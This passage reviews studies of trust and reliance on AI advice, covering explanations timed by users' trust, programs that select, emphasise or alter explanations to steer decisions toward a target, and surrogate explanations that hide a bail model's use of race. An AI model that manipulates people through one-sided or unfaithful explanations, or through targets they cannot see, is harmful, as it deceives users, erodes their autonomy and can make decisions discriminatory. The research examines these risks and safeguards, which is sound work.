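*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) compared explanations that people always see with explanations that a program shows only when they are expected to help, a comparison missing from the earlier work. Participants did 30 problems each. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. Afterward, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and this rating determined whether the program explained the AI's next answer. Some participants answered school science questions, with either a well-calibrated or an overconfident AI, and others were doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each group had 20 or 30 people.

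Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

In the first experiment, the adaptive program explained its answer only when trust was 4 or lower. On those trials, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower than among people who never saw explanations, and final answers were 10% to 19% more accurate. Showing explanations on every trial helped less. It made doctors less accurate, and people with little trust in the well-calibrated AI rejected even more of its correct answers. The researchers suspect these people had seen many misleading explanations and stopped believing them.

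In the second experiment, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong only when the user's trust was above 8. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% on those trials. Giving these reasons every time was again less useful. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse if they always saw the reasons than if they never did.

These results favour selective display more directly than the drone or image experiments do, but they are not conclusive. Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether adaptive explanations beat no explanations, but did not run a statistical test of whether they beat constant ones. They also compared trials on which trust was low or high. Because explanations can change trust, the low-trust trials in one group may have come from different kinds of people, or from different points in the series, than those in another.

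Waiting may also explain part of the effect. Participants could not give a final answer until 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared. In a later experiment, a ten-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown for ten seconds before its answer when trust was low, did not help.

The results held with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On trials with low or high trust, final answers were right 68% of the time with adaptive explanations and 58% without. All these experiments concern adoption, because participants saw the AI's answer before deciding.

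High trust can also be justified. Someone who rates their trust in a highly accurate AI at 9 may be right, yet the program would still give them reasons to doubt it. Okamura and Yamada's program avoids this mistake by comparing the AI with the person. Presenting arguments for the AI's answer when trust is low and against it when trust is high also steers people, even when it makes them more accurate.

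### Knowing when someone needs a cue

Srinivasan and Thomason's program timed its explanations using trust ratings that people gave after every problem. Few people would tolerate giving these ratings in daily work, so the researchers tried to infer trust from the record of answers and results, using four simple formulas and a trained model. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings. None of the five methods had an F-score above 0.50 for detecting either low or high trust.

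Other behaviour may be a better sign of over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identified five patterns that tended to accompany it, including frequently copying the model's text into a document and spending very little time on the task description before writing the first prompt. When a user copies frequently, a program could highlight names and numbers in the pasted text for them to check. These signals would be useful where people never click "AI" or "Yourself", but using them to trigger cues is a design proposal, and some people who copy a lot may have already checked the text.

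*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) does not take people's trust into account. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which option earns the most reward in which circumstances. From the details of a case and the opinions of both the person and the AI, the algorithm estimates the best decision and marks whether to trust each opinion. On data from three earlier studies, following it would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the participants' actual decisions did. But no participant saw its signals, and the figures were calculated as if people would always follow them. People who watched the drone or read distorted images often ignored good information, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

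Fukuchi and Yamada suggested using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to weigh the benefit of a cue against the burden of showing it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes such a program. At each step it does nothing, suggests an action or gives a reminder, and its reward falls when it intervenes. Such a program learns to maximize reward over a whole series of steps, so it could in principle show a cue now to improve later choices, which Pred-RC cannot do.

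Testing whether timing matters requires giving the same help at different times. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 people who answered difficult knowledge questions. A program used mouse movements and the electrical activity of the skin to predict when someone was struggling, and a language model then offered a clarification. Each participant also had periods in which help came at random or in which the program adjusted its timing in the wrong direction. Well-timed help raised accuracy from 41% to 62%. The help concerned the questions rather than an AI's reliability, but the same design could test Pred-RC by showing each worker equal numbers of confidence figures at predicted, random and deliberately poor moments.

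Even a well-timed cue may not change behaviour. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. A second language model checked each chatbot reply for problems such as overconfidence, flattery or invented facts. A small label under the reply showed whether it had found any, and users could click on the label for details. Nearly all participants reported becoming more aware of such problems, but this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in how they used chatbots. The label was designed to be easy to ignore, and it was about the AI's reply, whereas the words in the drone experiment were about the user's own choice.

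People can also get used to a warning within two weeks, and an average over the whole period can hide this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) divides the effect of a decision aid at a given time into two parts. The immediate effect is how much the aid would change the decisions of someone using it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference that earlier exposure makes.

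Measuring both a warning's immediate effect and habituation to it takes three groups: one that never sees the warning, one that first sees it on the fortieth trial and one that sees it on every trial. If, on the fortieth trial, the second group keeps 30 more tasks per hundred than the first instead of delegating them to the AI, and the third keeps only 10 more than the first, the immediate effect is 30 points and the habituation effect is −20. Adding a fourth group that sees the warning only when a program predicts it is needed would show how much of that 20-point loss selective display prevents.

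Habituation can also change which warnings people follow without changing how many. After forty trials, someone might still act on half the warnings, but only on those that confirm a doubt they already had. The warnings would then seem as influential as before while preventing fewer mistakes.

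## When choosing explanations becomes steering

Pred-RC predicts how a confidence figure will change a person's choice and uses that prediction to decide whether to show it. A program can choose between explanations in the same way. It calculates which decision is best, then uses a model of the user to estimate what the person will do after seeing each possible set of explanations. It shows the set that should bring the person closest to that decision. The procedure doesn't check whether the decision is right, or whether the chosen explanations fairly represent the reasons on each side.

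### Selecting explanations for a trader

In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) built such a program, X-Selector, for a simulated stock market. Participants received three million virtual yen and traded shares in one Japanese company for 60 days. Each day they entered a first order based on the price chart alone. They then saw an AI's probabilities that the price would rise, fall or stay about level, along with explanations, and entered a final order.

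Nine explanations were available each day. Three were heat maps showing which parts of the chart counted most towards each outcome. The other six were sentences by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had asked to justify each outcome. The program therefore always had arguments for a rise, a fall and a level price, whatever the AI predicted. It chose among them in three steps:

1. A component trained to maximise profit calculates a target order, *t*, from the AI's probabilities.
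2. The user model predicts the person's final order, *u*(*x*), for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of explanations, *x*. It uses the day, the AI's probabilities, the person's gains or losses so far and their first order.
3. The program shows the combination with the smallest gap |*u*(*x*) − *t*|.

Suppose the target is for the user to buy 300 shares. If the model predicts that the user will order 100 shares after seeing all nine explanations and 280 after seeing only the arguments for a rise, the program shows only those arguments.

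Fukuchi and Yamada hid the target from participants to protect their autonomy. This followed libertarian paternalism, the idea of guiding people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

In a first experiment without X-Selector, 242 people completed the task. Among those who traded during a period when the AI predicted the right outcome 75% of the time, people who saw only the explanations for the most likely outcome earned more than people who saw all nine. Among those who traded during a period when the AI was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing, people who saw all nine explanations earned the most.

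Another 74 people then traded with X-Selector. In the accurate period, their orders followed the target more closely than the earlier groups' orders did, and they finished with more money. In the inaccurate period, X-Selector did not bring orders closer to the target, and people earned less than those who had seen all nine explanations. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that participants noticed the AI's poor record and ignored the guidance. But how closely people followed the target was almost unrelated to their final wealth (a correlation of 0.05), so ignoring the guidance didn't make them trade better.

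The researchers compared groups recruited at different times and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The user model's predictions correlated at only 0.43 with people's real orders. The model had also learned from other people's trades in the same simulation, so it might do worse on unfamiliar days.

### A robot that stresses some reasons

A program can also steer people without leaving anything out. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot*, had a small robot read out the arguments for all three outcomes. To emphasise an argument, the robot raised its voice, swung its left arm and lit up the rims of its eyes. Their program, DynEmph, could emphasise the arguments for none, one or two of the outcomes, which gives seven patterns. It predicted the effect of each pattern from the current day and the person's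 earlier trades, then chose the one that should bring the person closest to the target.

Participants started with one million yen and traded for 45 days, with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What the robot emphasised | People | Average final assets (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 1,007,900 |
| Arguments for the most likely outcome | 37 | 1,008,700 |
| Arguments picked at random, weighted by the AI's probabilities | 88 | 1,015,200 |
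| DynEmph's choice, with a learned target | 51 | 1,011,400 |
| DynEmph's choice, with a perfect target | 53 | 1,026,300 |

The second row leaves out one person with unusually high earnings. For the perfect target, the researchers gave the program the next day's price movement, which no real adviser would know. People did best with this version, but earnings varied so widely that its lead over random emphasis could be due to chance.

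Anyone who had followed the learned target exactly would have gained 90,000 yen, but the people guided toward it gained only 11,400 on average, slightly less than with random emphasis. Some of them traded against the target. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that DynEmph stressed the same arguments so persistently that people felt pushed, and turned against the robot when its guidance lost them money. They did not test this explanation. In the groups without DynEmph, emphasis helped weak traders but also reduced the number of very successful ones.

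### Did people remain free to choose?

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, call both methods nudges and argue that they preserve users' autonomy. Their evidence is a new analysis of the 51 people whom DynEmph had guided with the learned target. An algorithm sorted these people into four groups by their trades:

- Sixteen "AI-aligned" people followed the target closely and earned the most.
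- Ten "cautious" people traded little, followed the target only loosely and earned the second most.
- Fourteen "delayed" people followed it but reacted too slowly when it dropped sharply, and lost money as a result.
- Eleven "contrarian" people traded against it during the first half and earned the least.

Fukuchi and Yamada conclude from people's very different responses to the guidance that it left them free. Their best example is the cautious group, whose members did fairly well while ignoring much of the guidance. But the researchers had set the algorithm to find four groups, so finding four is not evidence in itself. Varied behaviour could also mean that the emphasis was too weak to influence some people or that others misread it. Participants also never saw the target, so they could not knowingly accept or refuse it. The researchers add that the target was good throughout, so the data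 cannot show whether this freedom would protect people from a bad one.

### The case for guidance and the case against

The first argument for guidance is that people have limited attention. At nine explanations a day, a person would see 540 over 60 days, and in the accurate period people did worse with all nine than with a selection. Designers also can't avoid some selection, because even if they show everything, they have to decide what comes first. If the presentation will influence people anyway, it seems better to choose one that improves their decisions.

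The objection is that the program can only bring people closer to its target. If the target is wrong, the same method produces over-reliance.

Suppose a worker who would read a distorted image correctly 80% of the time has to decide whether to delegate it to an AI. The program can show two true statements. One is that the AI reads most images in this style correctly. The other is that a line crosses one of the characters, and the AI often misreads crossed characters. The program estimates the AI's chance of success at 90%, so its target is for the worker to delegate.

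| Statements shown | Chance that the worker delegates | Accuracy if the AI's chance is really 90% | Accuracy if it is really 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the favourable one | 85% | 88.5% | 29% |
| Both | 55% | 85.5% | 47% |
| Only the unfavourable one | 25% | 82.5% | 65% |

The program shows only the favourable statement. Compared with showing both, this gains 3 percentage points if the estimate is right and loses 18 if the AI's real chance of being correct is 20%, so it helps on average only if the estimate is right for more than six in seven such images. Guidance is easier to justify for a worker who would read only half the images correctly. That worker gains 12 points when the estimate is right and loses 9 when it is wrong, so the estimate needs to be right only about 43% of the time.

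Designers have to select explanations somehow, but they don't have to choose them by their effect on the person's decision. They can instead show the best reason on each side, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. In the example, this would give the worker the one fact that could expose the program's mistake.

X-Selector failed to increase reliance on a bad target, which is somewhat reassuring. But those traders could watch the price every day and learn that the AI was unreliable. Someone making a single decision, or one whose result takes years to appear, would have no such warning.

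Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested the same method with good and bad targets. They trained user models on the choices of 272 people who received an AI's advice while judging someone's income, a defendant's risk of reoffending, or whether a text was biased or toxic. Each explanation was a set of scores for how much each feature had supposedly contributed to the AI's answer. A program started with random scores and adjusted them until the user model predicted the target decision. The scores' total still had to support the AI's recommendation, but the program never consulted the AI, so the scores did not describe how the AI had reached its answer.

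Explanations altered to steer people toward a target that combined the AI's answer with independent human judgement made them more accurate than standard explanations did in three of the four tasks. Li and Yin also tested discriminatory targets, such as predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, and people's decisions became significantly less fair in three of the four tasks. In both tests, people rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones, so user complaints would probably not reveal such manipulation.

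### Plausible explanations of bad answers

An explanation can mislead even if it predicts an AI's answers almost perfectly. In *How do I fool you?*, an early demonstration, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to judge whether defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then wrote simple rules that matched the model's answer in 98% of cases without mentioning either. This was possible because other facts about a defendant, such as their criminal record, can stand in for race and gender.

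The researchers asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw how it really worked, 9% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the substitute rules, which mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The difference is very large, although each version had only about ten readers and the students stated an opinion without relying on the model for any decision.

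Language models can now write a plausible argument for almost any answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation written by Llama 3.3, an open model. Ten answers were right and thirty were wrong. When people said they had judged by the explanation, they trusted right and wrong answers about equally (on average, 4.59 and 4.53 on a seven-point scale). When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers more (5.76 versus 4.47). Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone were among the most persuasive.

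The near-equal ratings probably overstate how easily people are fooled. Someone who spots an error is likely to credit their own knowledge, which removes them from the first comparison. The researchers also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand, so the experiment is a fair test of an attacker who selects explanations for persuasiveness but a poor guide to ordinary explanations. It also measured trust rather than reliance.

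Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates eight questions each from a hard engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants decided whether each answer was right and earned money for judging correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
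|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both the one-sided arguments and the full reasoning persuade people without informing them, but their figures support this only weakly. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, as an informative explanation would. Each percentage is also based on only about a hundred judgements, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

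Ordinary explanations from a language model can help people a good deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI. When they saw only its answers, they agreed with 63% of the right ones and avoided 28% of its errors. With explanations from a language model, they agreed with 89% of the right answers but still avoided only 48% of the errors. Bansal and colleagues had found that, on the same kind of question, explanations were persuasive even when wrong. They had written their arguments for wrong answers to match a preparation book, which may explain part of the contrast.

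### Why a provider may hide weaknesses

A company that earns money when people use its AI has a reason to steer them towards using it. It could give a program like X-Selector the target "delegate", or publish only its best results.

Economic theory predicts that when quality is easy to verify, good sellers will reveal it and buyers will assume the worst of those who don't. But Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that, in practice, sellers publish favourable facts and delay or hide the others. For example, an AI trained on poor data may score well on a standard test but fail in real use, so its provider would advertise the score and not mention the data.

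Erlei and colleagues simulated a market of this kind with 330 participants. Each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, alone or by delegating to one of ten simulated AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, but a third of the bad ones had a high accuracy score. Some participants saw these scores, while others saw no information about the AIs. The table shows how often an AI picked at random or from those with high scores would be right, and how much showing the scores improved participants' actual results.

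| Bad AIs among the ten | Random pick | Pick with a high score | Extra correct decisions per ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. With six bad AIs, people should therefore delegate only if they have the scores to guide them. With nine, three of the four AIs with high scores are bad, so even people who read the scores carefully should do the task themselves. People delegated about as often with the scores as without them, and their results improved because they chose better AIs.

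Thirty participants faced nine bad AIs and one good one, and saw the quality of each AI's training data, which identified the good one with certainty. They got about three more decisions right in every ten than people without information. Yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions when they could have used an AI that was right 90% of the time. Hiding weaknesses leads people to choose bad AIs, but revealing everything does not by itself eliminate under-reliance.

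The experiment had no real providers, and its scores were always truthful. It shows how buyers react to incomplete information, but the claim that providers would withhold the rest comes from research on other markets.

### Safeguards

The required accuracy score is the best tested of the safeguards, and it worked as long as bad AIs did not dominate the market. Presenting arguments on both sides has mixed support. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw both sides, but Bansal and colleagues found that a similar method did not improve accuracy. Palod and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2025. Kim and colleagues found that showing sources or inconsistencies reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers. Bo and colleagues found that several interventions reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate overall.

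Letting people question the AI may reveal what a fixed explanation leaves out. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six law students explore different explanations of the biased bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one still trusted the model. The result is promising, but six people are too few to establish that this approach works.

Other safeguards are only proposals. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest weakening the guidance when the AI is unsure or when the person does well alone. Li and Yin want companies to protect records of how people respond to AI, because building a user model requires such data. They also want companies to teach users how to read explanations. Erlei and colleagues recommend that regulators require providers to disclose a few standard facts about every AI in a fixed format, so that providers cannot pick only the flattering ones.

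None of the steering experiments tested whether people respond differently when they know that a program is choosing or stressing explanations to influence them. Fukuchi and Yamada note that X-Selector could easily display its target decision. A trader who saw "the program recommends buying 300 shares" could then compare the recommendation with the reasons and reject it.
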